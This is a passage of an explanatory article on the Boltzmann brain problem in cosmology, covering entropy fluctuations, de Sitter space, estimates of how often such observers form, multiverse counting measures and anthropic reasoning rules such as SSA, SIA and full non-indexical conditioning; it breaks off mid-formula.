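# The Boltzmann brain problem and self-undermining cosmologies

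## What is a Boltzmann brain, and how often would one form?

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms when randomly moving particles happen to fall into the arrangement of a working brain. Its memories arise from the same accident, so it may seem to remember a childhood or a physics degree it never had. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), the Austrian physicist who explained heat through the motion of atoms, but the idea came from later critics of one of his proposals.

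Physicists are interested in Boltzmann brains because some theories of the universe, possibly including the standard one, seem to imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, meaning observers who arose by physical and biological evolution after the Big Bang. Anyone who believes such a theory because of telescope observations then has reason to doubt that the telescopes ever existed. The physicist Sean Carroll calls a theory that undermines its own evidence in this way "cognitively unstable". In *Boltzmann's Universe* (2008), he also stressed that the brains serve as a reductio ad absurdum of a certain kind of cosmology, and that no one in the field thinks the world really works this way.

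### Entropy and fluctuations

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same at large scale. The molecules in a box of gas, for example, can sit in an enormous number of different positions without a noticeable change in temperature or pressure. If W is the number of such arrangements, the entropy is S = k log W, where k is a constant that fixes the units (set to 1 from here on). The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, though he never wrote it down, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004).

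The molecules of a gas can be arranged in vastly more ways when spread through a whole box than when gathered in one corner. So a gas that starts in the corner spreads out, and afterwards it almost always stays spread out. The second law of thermodynamics, the rule that the entropy of a closed system never falls, is therefore overwhelmingly likely to hold, but not certain. The state of highest entropy is thermal equilibrium, where nothing more changes on the large scale.

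"Almost always" leaves room for exceptions, and statistical mechanics gives their frequency. The probability that a system in equilibrium makes a downward jump in entropy of size ΔS is

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS).

Ten molecules will all be in the left half of their box about once in a thousand observations. For a hundred molecules, this happens about once in 10^30 observations. Gathering N molecules on one side lowers the entropy by N log 2, and the probability of finding them there is e^(−N log 2), or (1/2)^N. Doubling the entropy decrease squares this already small probability. Nearly everything about Boltzmann brains follows from how quickly the probability falls as the entropy decrease grows.

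### A dead universe with living corners

If everything runs down to equilibrium, a universe that has always existed should have done so long ago. The physicist George Francis FitzGerald raised this difficulty at a meeting in Oxford in 1894. Boltzmann replied in *Nature* in February 1895 with an idea he credited to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". On this view, the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and remains there, but a large enough universe will contain a small region that has fluctuated as far from equilibrium as one likes, and we live in such a region. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, finds an earlier version of the idea in the work of the English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston, who argued in 1879 that we must inhabit a part of the universe fit for life.

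In 1896 Ernst Zermelo, then an assistant to Max Planck in Berlin, challenged the proposal using a theorem Henri Poincaré had proved in 1890. Poincaré had shown that a mechanical system with a bounded range of positions and speeds will, from almost any starting state, eventually return arbitrarily close to that state. Zermelo concluded that the gas must eventually return to its corner, so its entropy must fall, and the second law cannot be strictly true of a world made of moving particles.

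Boltzmann's quickest answer to Zermelo was that nobody will live to see a recurrence. He estimated that a cubic centimetre of air would take about 10^(10^19) seconds to recur. As Roman Frigg observes in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), this doesn't address Zermelo's objection, which was that there is a contradiction in principle. The contradiction is removed only by giving up the strict second law and keeping the statistical version.

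That still leaves the question of why entropy is low now. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, notes that Boltzmann offered several explanations, not all consistent with one another. One was that the universe, or a very large part of it, began in a very improbable state. Boltzmann called this assumption unprovable. Physicists and philosophers now call it the past hypothesis and generally accept it. Another was Schuetz's idea, this time uncredited, that living regions about the size of our galaxy are scattered through a universe in equilibrium. According to Bettini, Boltzmann preferred this explanation because he disliked building a special beginning into the mechanics of the world. He was writing decades before anyone had evidence of a Big Bang.

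The astronomer Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931. Life may need a region out of equilibrium, but that region does not have to be as large as a galaxy, and small departures from equilibrium are exponentially more common than large ones. Eddington argued that if the only requirement is that mathematical physicists exist, the universe at any given date should show the "maximum disorganization which is not inconsistent with the existence of such creatures", but our surroundings are far more ordered than that.

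Albrecht (2003) writes in *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time* that this difficulty worried Boltzmann, but Carroll thinks he missed it. Boltzmann's 1895 text, reprinted in his collected papers, *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909), contains the premise of the difficulty, which is that a region is less likely to be in a given state the further that state is from equilibrium. His remedy there is to suppose a bigger universe. A bigger universe makes galaxy-sized fluctuations likely to occur somewhere, but it makes small ones more numerous in the same proportion, so it does not answer Eddington's objection.

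Richard Feynman turned the objection into a test in his lectures to Caltech undergraduates in the early 1960s. *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains* (Carroll, 2008) reproduces the passage. Feynman considered a box of thoroughly mixed white and black molecules in which one small part turns out to have white on one side and black on the other. If chance produced that order, the rest of the box is most likely still a grey mixture. Anyone who believes that the world is a fluctuation should therefore expect disorder wherever nobody has yet looked. Astronomers and geologists, however, keep finding order in new places. Feynman concluded that the order is "a memory of conditions when things started", and added that nobody yet understood why things started that way.

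This test uses Bayes's rule. Each theory's prior, its probability before one sees the evidence, is multiplied by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. If two theories have equal priors and the evidence is nine times as probable on the first, the first ends at 90 per cent. On the fluctuation theory, each newly found patch of order has a likelihood of roughly e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the extra decrease in entropy it requires, so the theory becomes much less probable than the past hypothesis almost at once, whatever reasonable priors one starts from. The test assumes that somebody really has looked in a new place, but an observer with false memories may only seem to have done so.

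### From a galaxy down to a brain

Albrecht explains that under the fluctuation theory, the most likely world is the smallest and shortest-lived one that fits the facts to be explained. Suppose the only fact to explain is that you are sitting in a room that has existed for an hour. By far the most likely fluctuation is a lone room surrounded by chaos, which destroys it as soon as the hour is up. A fluctuation that includes the building or the city is rarer, and the most likely one is again only just large enough. For a fuller account, Albrecht refers readers to *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later used the book's discussion when they applied the reasoning to modern cosmology.

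In his 1996 essay *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, the physicist Jean Bricmont pointed out that, on Boltzmann's theory, the most probable assumption is that only his own brain has just fluctuated out of equilibrium, with all its perceptions and memories encoded in its neurons, and that no stars, planets or other people exist. He called this a scientific version of solipsism. A fluctuation that produced the whole observed universe would be less probable, because it would have to produce the same brain and a great deal else.

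On Earth, natural selection builds brains far more effectively than chance does. It can do so because the biosphere is very far from equilibrium, which is a result of the low entropy of the early universe. In a universe that starts at equilibrium, evolution could begin only after a fluctuation had produced a whole biosphere or a young universe. Carroll argues that such a fluctuation is enormously less likely than one that assembles a brain directly, so anyone who objects that brains evolve is assuming the low-entropy start that Boltzmann's theory was meant to explain.

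The brain's memories would correspond to no past events, for much the same reason. In ordinary life, a photograph of a birthday party resembles the party because both descend from a common orderly past. Under the laws of physics, however, what a system does next depends only on its present state, not on how it reached that state. A photograph could therefore fluctuate into existence without any party having taken place, and a party twenty years earlier would require a second, hugely improbable fluctuation. Huw Price argues in *The Thermodynamic Arrow* (2004) that, on Boltzmann's theory, the texts of Shakespeare's plays are vastly more likely to be a recent fluctuation than the work of a man called Shakespeare four centuries earlier.

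Larger fluctuations do occur, only less often. Some would include a body, a chair, a desk with papers on it, perhaps a whole planet. A fluctuation of this sort, containing an observer together with surroundings, is a Boltzmann observer, and it can match an ordinary observer's local situation exactly. The difference matters a good deal later on. A person can perhaps rule out being a bare brain adrift in a void by noticing that there is a floor. Noticing a floor does nothing to rule out being a Boltzmann observer, whose floor is equally solid. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freak observers" are a broader class, which takes in any observer whom chance produces with experiences that do not reflect its surroundings.)

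### Why the problem came back after 1998

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about Boltzmann brains. Boltzmann had assumed an eternal supply of particles in a fixed space, but the universe turned out to have been expanding from a hot beginning about 14 billion years ago. Cosmologists expected it either to collapse long before a brain could form by fluctuation, or to expand forever and thin out until nothing was left to make one.

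In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, Λ, an energy of empty space that does not dilute as space grows. If Λ is constant, the universe will approach de Sitter space, the empty, accelerating geometry that a positive Λ produces. Each observer there has a horizon, about 10^10 light-years away, beyond which space recedes too fast for any signal to reach them.

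Quantum theory gives that horizon a temperature. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes radiate, and soon afterwards he and Gary Gibbons showed that the de Sitter horizon also produces thermal radiation, with a temperature of √(Λ/12π²) in units where the usual constants equal one. For the measured Λ this is about 10^−33 electronvolts, or some 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero, and it never falls any further. An eternal system at a fixed temperature looks a lot like the dead universe that Boltzmann described. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind warned in 2002 that this poses a problem for the standard model of cosmology itself, even without a multiverse.

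The thin radiation consists of photons and gravitons, the quanta of light and gravity, which don't clump together into a brain. Very rarely, two energetic quanta collide and produce a particle and its antiparticle. Even more rarely, many such collisions leave enough matter close together to form a brain. Carroll argues that the brain would then assemble gradually, because a typical fluctuation looks like its own decay in reverse. A brain left in empty space would freeze and slowly fall apart, so a Boltzmann brain would typically come together piece by piece and warm up at the end.

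### Carroll's two universes

How often would this happen? Carroll's estimate treats the far future as a thermal gas at the de Sitter temperature, which is itself a contested assumption. In such a gas each particle carries an energy of about the temperature T, and the entropy is roughly the number of particles. Making an object of mass M (measured as energy) uses up M/T of them, so the entropy falls by

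ΔS = M/T.

Suppose a working brain needs at least 6×10^23 protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. Each has a mass of about 10^9 electronvolts, so M is about 6×10^32 electronvolts. Dividing M by 10^−33 electronvolts gives ΔS of about 10^66, so brains form at a rate of around e^(−10^66).

Carroll then compares two hypothetical universes, each about as large as the part of ours that we can observe. Universe A lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours. Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds, the recurrence time for a system with the entropy of our future de Sitter space, about 10^122. Ordinary observers appear only in the aftermath of the Big Bang, so both universes have the same number of them. Carroll puts that number between 10^11, roughly the number of people who have lived on Earth, and 10^124, which allows an extravagant 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars. The number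 of Boltzmann brains is the rate at which they form per unit volume, multiplied by the universe's volume and lifetime.

| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10^18 | e^(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | e^(−10^66) × 10^96, in effect none | about e^(10^122) |

In universe B, the rarity of the brains barely affects the exponent in the answer. Multiplying e^(10^122) by e^(−10^66) subtracts 10^66 from 10^122, which reduces the exponent by one part in 10^56.

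For the same reason, the choice of units hardly matters. The rate above is stated without any, though in most of physics that would be a mistake. Converting a lifetime from seconds to Planck times, the shortest interval with any meaning in current physics, multiplies the number by about 10^43, which adds roughly 100 to an exponent of 10^122. Carroll's paper gives the volume as 10^78 cubic centimetres where the figure fits cubic metres, but this error of a factor of a million has no effect on the result.

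The definition of a brain matters almost as little. A complete human brain has over a thousand times the mass that Carroll assumed, which raises ΔS to about 10^69 but leaves both columns of the table unchanged. For a Boltzmann observer together with an entire Earth, the same formula gives a ΔS of a little under 10^94. Such observers are far rarer than bare brains, but universe B still produces about e^(10^122) of them, far more than its ordinary observers. ΔS reaches 10^122 only for an object of some 10^80 protons and neutrons, about as many as the observable universe contains, and gravity would make the formula inaccurate for objects much smaller than that. Universe A is so short-lived that, at this temperature, not even one electron would be expected to form by fluctuation, so counting smaller objects as brains would not change its result either. Carroll concludes that the share of Boltzmann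 brains among all observers will nearly always be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether such fluctuations happen in a universe at all and whether it lasts long enough for them.

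## Which cosmologies predict more Boltzmann brains than people?

The standard model of cosmology becomes Carroll's universe B if the cosmological constant never changes, empty space never decays into anything else, and de Sitter space fluctuates the way a gas does. Physicists have questioned all three conditions. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind began the modern argument in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002). Without mentioning brains, they asked how a universe in permanent equilibrium would come to contain a world like ours, and what sort of history that world would have.

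### The universe as a sealed box

Many string theorists had concluded that the inside and outside of a black hole do not have independent contents, and that a consistent theory should describe only what one observer can reach. Dyson and colleagues applied the same rule to the de Sitter horizon. In their description, the entire system is the observer's causal patch, the region that can both send signals to the observer and receive signals back. Ordinary quantum mechanics governs this patch, and nothing exists beyond the horizon.

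The area of such a box's horizon limits its entropy to about 10^120 (a rounder figure for the 10^122 used above). A system with finite entropy has discrete energy levels, so a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies and the patch keeps returning close to its earlier states, without end. It will eventually even return to inflation, the burst of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists place in the first fraction of a second. The typical wait for a fluctuation is about e^(S − S′), where S is the entropy of equilibrium and S′ is the entropy of the fluctuation. Inflation starts with an entropy of only about 10^10, so the wait is about e^(10^120). Dyson and colleagues suggest that dismissing such times as unphysical may reflect a very narrow view of time.

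The wait does no harm because nobody experiences it, but inflation is not the only way to reach a world like ours. Dyson and colleagues put the entropy of the matter we can observe today at about 10^100, so about e^(10^100) microscopic states look just like our world. An inflationary beginning has only e^(10^10) states. The laws of quantum mechanics carry each state to exactly one later state, so no more than e^(10^10) of today's possible states can have come from inflation. All the others, traced backwards, lead to the heat bath without passing through a normal Big Bang. Each of those histories requires a series of extremely unlikely coincidences, and moving a few particles at the start would ruin it. But they so outnumber the inflationary histories that, if chance alone sets the starting point, our world almost certainly has one of them.

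Worlds that differ from ours are more common still. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A world could instead have radiation at 10 degrees and otherwise match ours, including in the amounts of the various chemical elements. No normal history leads to such a world, because its hotter early universe would have destroyed the fragile nuclei. But if the state is run backwards, it also ends up in the heat bath, so some starting point must lead to it. Radiation at 10 degrees contains about fifty times as many photons as radiation at 2.7 degrees, and correspondingly more entropy. A recurring universe should therefore produce vastly more inhabited worlds at 10 degrees than at the 2.7 degrees astronomers measure.

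An outside agent who started the universe in a low-entropy state would make only the first cycle normal, and the endless later cycles would outnumber it. Dyson and colleagues trace the result to three assumptions: the cosmological constant is fundamental, the black-hole rule applies to de Sitter space, and quantum evolution never merges two states into one. They hesitantly give up the first and suggest that "we do not live in a world with a true cosmological constant".

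### Inflation against the plain Big Bang

Albrecht and Sorbo, in *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), turned this argument into a contest between fluctuations. If the box spends equal time in each of its microscopic states, the probability of a fluctuation is the number of states at its lowest point divided by the number of all states:

P = e^(S_F) / e^(S_Λ) = e^(S_F − S_Λ).

Here S_F is the lowest entropy the whole system reaches during the fluctuation, and S_Λ is the entropy of empty de Sitter space. This is the rule P ∝ e^(−ΔS) again.

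Their first two contestants are a universe that begins with inflation, at an entropy of 10^10, and a hot Big Bang that appears without any inflation, at 10^85. The paper labels the second one "BB", which stands for Big Bang and has nothing to do with brains. The ratio is

P_I / P_BB = e^(10^10 − 10^85) ≈ e^(−10^85),

so inflation loses overwhelmingly. This is the reverse of what cosmologists expected. Inflation appealed to them because it can start in a tiny region, which ought to make it an easy fluctuation.

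Albrecht and Sorbo explain this by comparing two fluctuations in a box of radiation. In one, the radiation from a cubic centimetre in the corner squeezes into a cubic millimetre. In the other, the radiation from two cubic centimetres squeezes into the same space. The first is more likely by a factor of about e^(5×10^8) because it leaves more of the box in equilibrium. The formula must therefore use the entropy of the whole box, including the undisturbed part. Under the causal-patch rule, however, an inflating region forms its own horizon, and nothing outside that horizon counts as a separate system. The whole universe then has an entropy of 10^10, and leaving the surroundings undisturbed no longer adds to the calculated probability of inflation.

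Albrecht and Sorbo next included the entropy of the surroundings. A small lump of matter in de Sitter space slightly shrinks the horizon, which lowers the total entropy by about √(S_Λ S_F). With S_Λ at 10^122, the reduction is 10^66 for inflation and about 3×10^103 for the plain Big Bang. Inflation, the smaller fluctuation, is now more likely by a factor of about e^(3×10^103). This shortcut breaks the causal-patch rule, so they also did a more careful calculation in which a small lump forms and then tunnels into an inflating state. (Tunnelling is the quantum process by which a system crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb.) Inflation was again more likely than the plain Big Bang.

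According to Vilenkin's *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* (2006), Albrecht and Sorbo coined the term "Boltzmann's brains". Vilenkin believed that the astronomer Martin Rees was the first to discuss such brains, in 1997, though Bricmont's essay came out a year earlier. By the causal-patch count, a lone brain is still more likely than any kind of universe. But if inflation starts easily, a single inflating region can produce a huge universe full of brains, along with bodies, planets and microwave radiation. Albrecht and Sorbo knew of no other idea that might resolve the paradox.

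Whether it does so depends mostly on how the seed's mass compares with the brain's. The suppression exponent √(S_Λ S_F) is Carroll's M/T in another form, and a seed of inflation with an entropy of 10^10 has a mass of about a gram. Such a seed is far more likely than a human brain weighing over a kilogram, but only about as likely as the one-gram brain in Carroll's estimate. The number of observers in the resulting universe barely matters beside exponents of this size, unless that number is infinite. The tunnelling calculation favours inflation more clearly, because the lump can be much lighter than a gram. If it has the smallest mass that current physics can describe, the exponent falls to about 10^61, and inflation restarts long before the first brain appears.

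Lloyd (2016), in *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem*, used a different argument to reach the same condition, that ordinary brains dominate as long as making a Boltzmann brain takes more energy than restarting inflation. The conclusion depends entirely on whether the region outside the horizon counts, a question Albrecht and Sorbo left to a future theory of quantum gravity.

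### Does anything happen in empty space?

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, reject the comparison between numbers of Boltzmann brains and people. They argue that physicists use the word "fluctuation" too loosely. A quantum state can stay unchanged even though a quantity such as position has no definite value and measurements of it would give scattered results. In a gas, by contrast, the molecules keep moving even when the temperature and pressure are constant, and in a laboratory, a device actually makes the measurements and records the scatter.

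A brain can form only if something changes, and in the de Sitter vacuum the quantum state is the same at every moment. Boddy and colleagues work within the many-worlds interpretation, on which every outcome of a measurement occurs on its own branch and the quantum state is all there is, so no hidden particles are moving while the state stays the same. Nothing acts as a measuring device either, because a particle detector left in de Sitter space would come to equilibrium with the radiation and stop changing. Disturbances left over from the Big Bang cross the horizon within billions of years, so at most a small number of brains could form before the state settled into the vacuum.

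Lloyd objects that one can also describe a stationary state as a combination of changing histories. His simplest example is a quantum oscillator, roughly a tiny pendulum, in its state of lowest energy. The oscillator doesn't change when described by its energy, but it cycles steadily when described by its phase, the stage it has reached in its swing. Each description assigns consistent probabilities to sequences of events, though the two can't be combined. Thermal states, such as that of de Sitter space, allow many different histories that include fluctuations.

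Boddy, Carroll and Pollack reply in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) that the mathematics is correct but doesn't determine what happens. They argue that an equally consistent description has nothing happening, so on Lloyd's approach the number of observers would depend on how a physicist chose to describe the universe. Their own criterion requires an objective division between a system and the environment that records its state, and they offer it only as a tentative conjecture. Carroll later passed on a further objection from Bennett and Riedel, that a patch could look stationary overall while containing real events if the environment outside it held a different record for each course of events. According to *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015), even committed defenders of many-worlds, such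 as Carroll and David Wallace, disagree about whether a stationary state means that nothing happens.

The proposal also does not cover the case that Dyson, Kleban and Susskind described. In a closed patch with a finite number of states, disturbances cannot leave. The horizon absorbs them and eventually sends them back, and Boddy and colleagues agree that recurrences and Boltzmann brains would then follow. Their proposal requires an infinite number of states, which would be available if, for example, our vacuum can decay into one with no cosmological constant. A vacuum without the fluctuations that make brains also lacks the fluctuations that could restart inflation, so anyone who accepts the argument cannot use Albrecht and Sorbo's way of avoiding the problem.

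### Will the universe last long enough?

Empty space may be unstable. If a lower-energy vacuum exists, a bubble of it can appear at random and expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, calculated how often this must happen to keep the number of Boltzmann brains finite. He counted all the observers who ever live in one patch of space as it expands with the universe. The patch grows exponentially, so if bubbles appear too rarely, it grows faster than they destroy it, and the surviving volume and the number of brains in it become infinite. Bubbles must therefore form at a rate of more than Λ²/4π per unit volume per unit time, which would give our universe a half-life of less than 19 billion years.

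Page notes that at the minimum decay rate, there is about a one-in-a-billion chance per century that everyone would die at once, equivalent to an average of about seven deaths per century. He had doubts, because in one model of the decay the mass of a hypothetical particle, the gravitino, has to fall within a range only 0.6 per cent wide. The need for observers cannot explain this, since a universe that decayed more slowly would also contain them. Known physics points to a much slower decay. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, is not in its lowest-energy state. Calculations often put the lifetime of our vacuum above 10^100 years, with very large uncertainties. That is far too long for Page's count, but negligible compared with the roughly e^(10^66) years that a brain takes to form.

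The other possibility is that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is not constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from Arizona, reported that its data, combined with other surveys, fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernovae the analysis included, below the five that physicists usually want before they announce a discovery. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, call a constant vacuum energy "plausible but not certain". A confirmed change would not by itself eliminate Boltzmann brains, because dark energy could weaken for a while and then settle at a smaller positive value. That would lead to a colder de Sitter space, where brains take even longer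 to form but still have unlimited time to do so.

### Counting in an infinite universe

Page's method counts observers in a single patch. But many models of inflation imply that it always continues somewhere, producing "pocket universes" like ours, each of which may go on to produce others. There are then infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, and the ratio between them is undefined without a counting rule, which cosmologists call a measure. Similarly, the proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. About half the numbers in any long stretch are even if the list runs 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, but only about a third are if the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes the choice of measure as an unsolved problem.

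The obvious rule, called the proper-time cutoff, is to count everything that happens before some time on a clock and then let that time go to infinity. Inflating space grows so quickly that, at any cutoff, recently formed pockets vastly outnumber older ones. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) explains that humans should then have evolved very early, when conditions were still hostile to life. Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and I-Sheng Yang named these premature observers "Boltzmann babies" in 2007. Faster vacuum decay would not remove them, because they appear soon after a pocket forms.

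Bousso and Freivogel, in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse* (2006), propose counting only what lies in one causal patch. The patch has a fixed size at late times, so a single bubble of new vacuum soon fills it. The old vacuum therefore only has to decay before the first brain forms, which is exponentially easier than decaying within 20 billion years. But this has to be true of every kind of vacuum that can produce brains, including those with a larger cosmological constant, where space is hotter and brains form sooner. Whether the measure succeeds depends on whether all these vacua decay in time, and sources differ. De Simone and colleagues list it as free of the problem, while *Cycles in the Multiverse* (2011) says that brains proliferate in it without bound.

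Instead of using a clock, the scale-factor cutoff counts everything that happens before space has expanded by a given factor, then lets that factor grow. Rapidly inflating regions reach the limit sooner, so they lose the advantage they have under a clock-based cutoff. An old, empty pocket still grows and makes brains, but the number of new pockets with ordinary observers grows at least as fast. The ratio of brains to people is therefore finite, and De Simone and colleagues show that it depends on how fast brains form and how fast vacua decay.

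| What one counts | What it takes to avoid a majority of brains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one expanding patch of space | Our vacuum has a half-life under 19 billion years | Unexplained fine-tuning |
| Everyone before a given clock time | Decay does not help | Observers should appear far too early |
| Everyone in one causal patch | Every vacuum decays before it makes a brain | Results depend on how the multiverse began |
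| Everyone before space has stretched by a given factor | Vacua decay faster than they make brains | Several versions of the cutoff exist |

De Simone and colleagues say that measures on which brains greatly outnumber normal observers "should be ruled out". Physicists often reject theories for bad predictions, and they can reject a measure for the same reason, provided our observations show that we are not brains. The reasoning becomes circular if someone picks a measure because it gets rid of the brains, then cites it as evidence that there are few of them. We have more reason to trust a measure if it also solves other problems, as the scale-factor cutoff does with the premature observers, or if it leads to a prediction that could have turned out false.

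*Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space* (Freivogel and Lippert, 2008) tested the prediction that vacua decay before they produce Boltzmann brains. According to the paper, every measure that was still viable and had known predictions required this of all vacua. The paper put the limit on a vacuum's lifetime at about e^(10^40) times the age of the universe, with an uncertainty of 20 in the upper exponent. It then calculated the lifetimes of one well-studied class of string-theory vacua, without using any assumption about observers. On general grounds, these vacua could have lasted for roughly the recurrence time, which would have exceeded the limit. The longest calculated lifetime was about e^(10^22), well below it. This supports the prediction, but it covers only a small part of string theory, and the figure is very sensitive to an assumption about the geometry of the extra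 dimensions.

### A periodic universe

Carroll and colleagues (2026) use Boltzmann brains to set a numerical limit in the setting where they are hardest to avoid, an eternal universe with a finite number of quantum states. Such a universe normally moves through its possible states and undergoes an immense number of small fluctuations before returning approximately to its initial state. But if the gaps between its energy levels are all whole-number multiples of one tiny energy ω, it returns exactly after a time T = 2π/ω (in units where ħ = 1). It then follows a closed loop that misses most of its possible states, so small fluctuations need not vastly outnumber large ones. If the loop includes a Big Bang, one occurs in every cycle. When Carroll and colleagues simulated a toy version with 111 dimensions, its entropy fell to the minimum once per period, with only small dips in between.

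Brains still form during the long, quiet part of each cycle, at a rate of about e^(−10^66). To keep them in the minority, the cycle must be shorter than about e^(10^66) in any unit of time. It must also last at least around 10^10 years, because ω should not exceed the energy of a photon whose wavelength equals the width of the horizon. Without special arrangement, one might expect a period nearer e^(10^122), which would leave brains in an overwhelming majority. Carroll and colleagues think a shorter period is reasonable, since even then ω would be far smaller than any energy in particle physics. They write "We have no idea" about why the energy levels should line up so neatly or why the cycle should pass through a state of such low entropy.

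## Is our experience evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains?

Physicists who reject a measure because it puts people in the minority assume that our observations show we are not Boltzmann brains. But in a big enough universe, chance produces every possible observation somewhere. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) asked how anyone could test a theory of such a universe.

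### Testing theories of a very big universe

In Bostrom's example, black holes emit random radiation, so each has a tiny chance of emitting any physical object, including a brain in any particular state. If there are infinitely many black holes, one of them emits a brain that seems to remember measuring the microwave background at 2.7 degrees, and another emits a brain that seems to remember measuring it at 3.1.

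Suppose the true temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin on theory T1 and 3.1 kelvin on theory T2. Both theories make it certain that somebody, if only by chance, has the experience of reading 2.7. By Bayes's rule, evidence that is equally probable on two theories leaves their odds unchanged, so astronomers' readings of 2.7 would give no reason to prefer T1. Counting only readings from real instruments doesn't help, because chance also produces instruments and the laboratories around them.

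Bostrom considers this conclusion absurd and attributes it to an incomplete description of the evidence. Astronomers know not only that someone has read 2.7 but that they themselves have. To use this extra fact, they need a rule for how likely they were to have that experience under each theory. Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a certain group, called your reference class.

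He illustrates the rule with three people in separate rooms. If a fair coin lands heads, two of them have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. Somebody has a black beard either way, but a random person is twice as likely to have one after heads, so your probability for heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. In the same way, a microwave background reading of 2.7 kelvin favours T1, because nearly everyone who measures the background gets that reading if T1 is true, while only the deluded and a few people in very unusual places get it if T2 is true.

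This solution assumes that freak observers are rare. Bostrom supposes that for every freak observer, trillions upon trillions of regular observers evolved on planets. If Boltzmann brains are the vast majority of observers under both T1 and T2, the fraction of observers who seem to read 2.7 is almost the same under each, and we can no longer use SSA to tell the theories apart. Astronomers then need another reason to set aside theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

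### The standard argument and its rivals

SSA seems to supply that reason too. In a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, a random observer would almost certainly be one. I am not one, so I probably don't live in such a universe. For the short-lived universe A and the long-lived universe B described earlier, Carroll takes the likelihood to be the fraction of observers who are ordinary, which is about 1 for A and e^(−10^122) for B. No reasonable difference in priors could make up for this difference in likelihood.

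Carroll accepts the conclusion but not the argument, because nobody can observe that they are an ordinary observer. Feynman's test doesn't settle the matter, because in a fluctuating universe almost everyone who remembers looking at the microwave background again and finding it still there is a fluctuation, and so is the memory. The only evidence anyone can use is that the world appears orderly.

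Even if we could know that we are ordinary observers, the argument would fail under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights theories in proportion to how many observers they contain. If N_OO is the number of ordinary observers and N_BB the number of brains, SIA multiplies a theory's prior by N_OO + N_BB. The standard argument then multiplies it by the likelihood, N_OO / (N_OO + N_BB). The two factors multiply to N_OO, which is the same for both universes, so the evidence against universe B disappears.

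Bostrom objects to SIA with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) gives a version in which two cosmological theories are equally plausible, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely before anyone does an experiment. If experiments then seem to refute it, the philosopher still believes it, because the chance of fraud or a faulty instrument is far greater than one in a trillion.

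SSA can be presumptuous as well, as the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued in 2007. In their example, which Carroll retells, biochemists conclude that there is a 50 per cent chance that life arose in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it did, a trillion intelligent Jovians are alive today. If the Jovians exist, they make up more than 99 per cent of the solar system's intelligent observers. Under SSA, the fact that we are human therefore reduces the probability that Jovians exist from 50 per cent to less than one per cent, even though nobody has looked for life on Jupiter.

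Hartle and Srednicki proposed that a cosmological theory should have two separate parts. One describes the physical universe, including how many observers of each kind it contains. The other, which they call a xerographic distribution, gives the probability that we are any particular one of those observers. If we combine a universe full of Boltzmann brains with a uniform distribution, our apparent ordinariness counts heavily against the pair. But if we combine the same universe with a distribution that gives all the probability to ordinary observers, the pair predicts what we see, and the standard argument has no force against it.

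Carroll objects that the second distribution depends on whether an observer's evidence for a low-entropy past is genuine or a fluctuation, which no observer can know. Choosing that distribution amounts to assuming the desired answer. He prefers Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which takes everything an observer remembers and perceives and conditions only on the fact that someone in the universe has exactly those memories and perceptions. Carroll adds that if several observers do, you are equally likely to be any one of them.

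FNC leaves the probability of Jovians at 50 per cent, because no Jovian has a human's memories. Combining SIA with SSA gives the same answer. Neal would abandon both assumptions, which he considers ad hoc, but he shows that for two theories with equal priors, the combination makes the probability of theory A

P(A) = D_A / (D_A + D_B),

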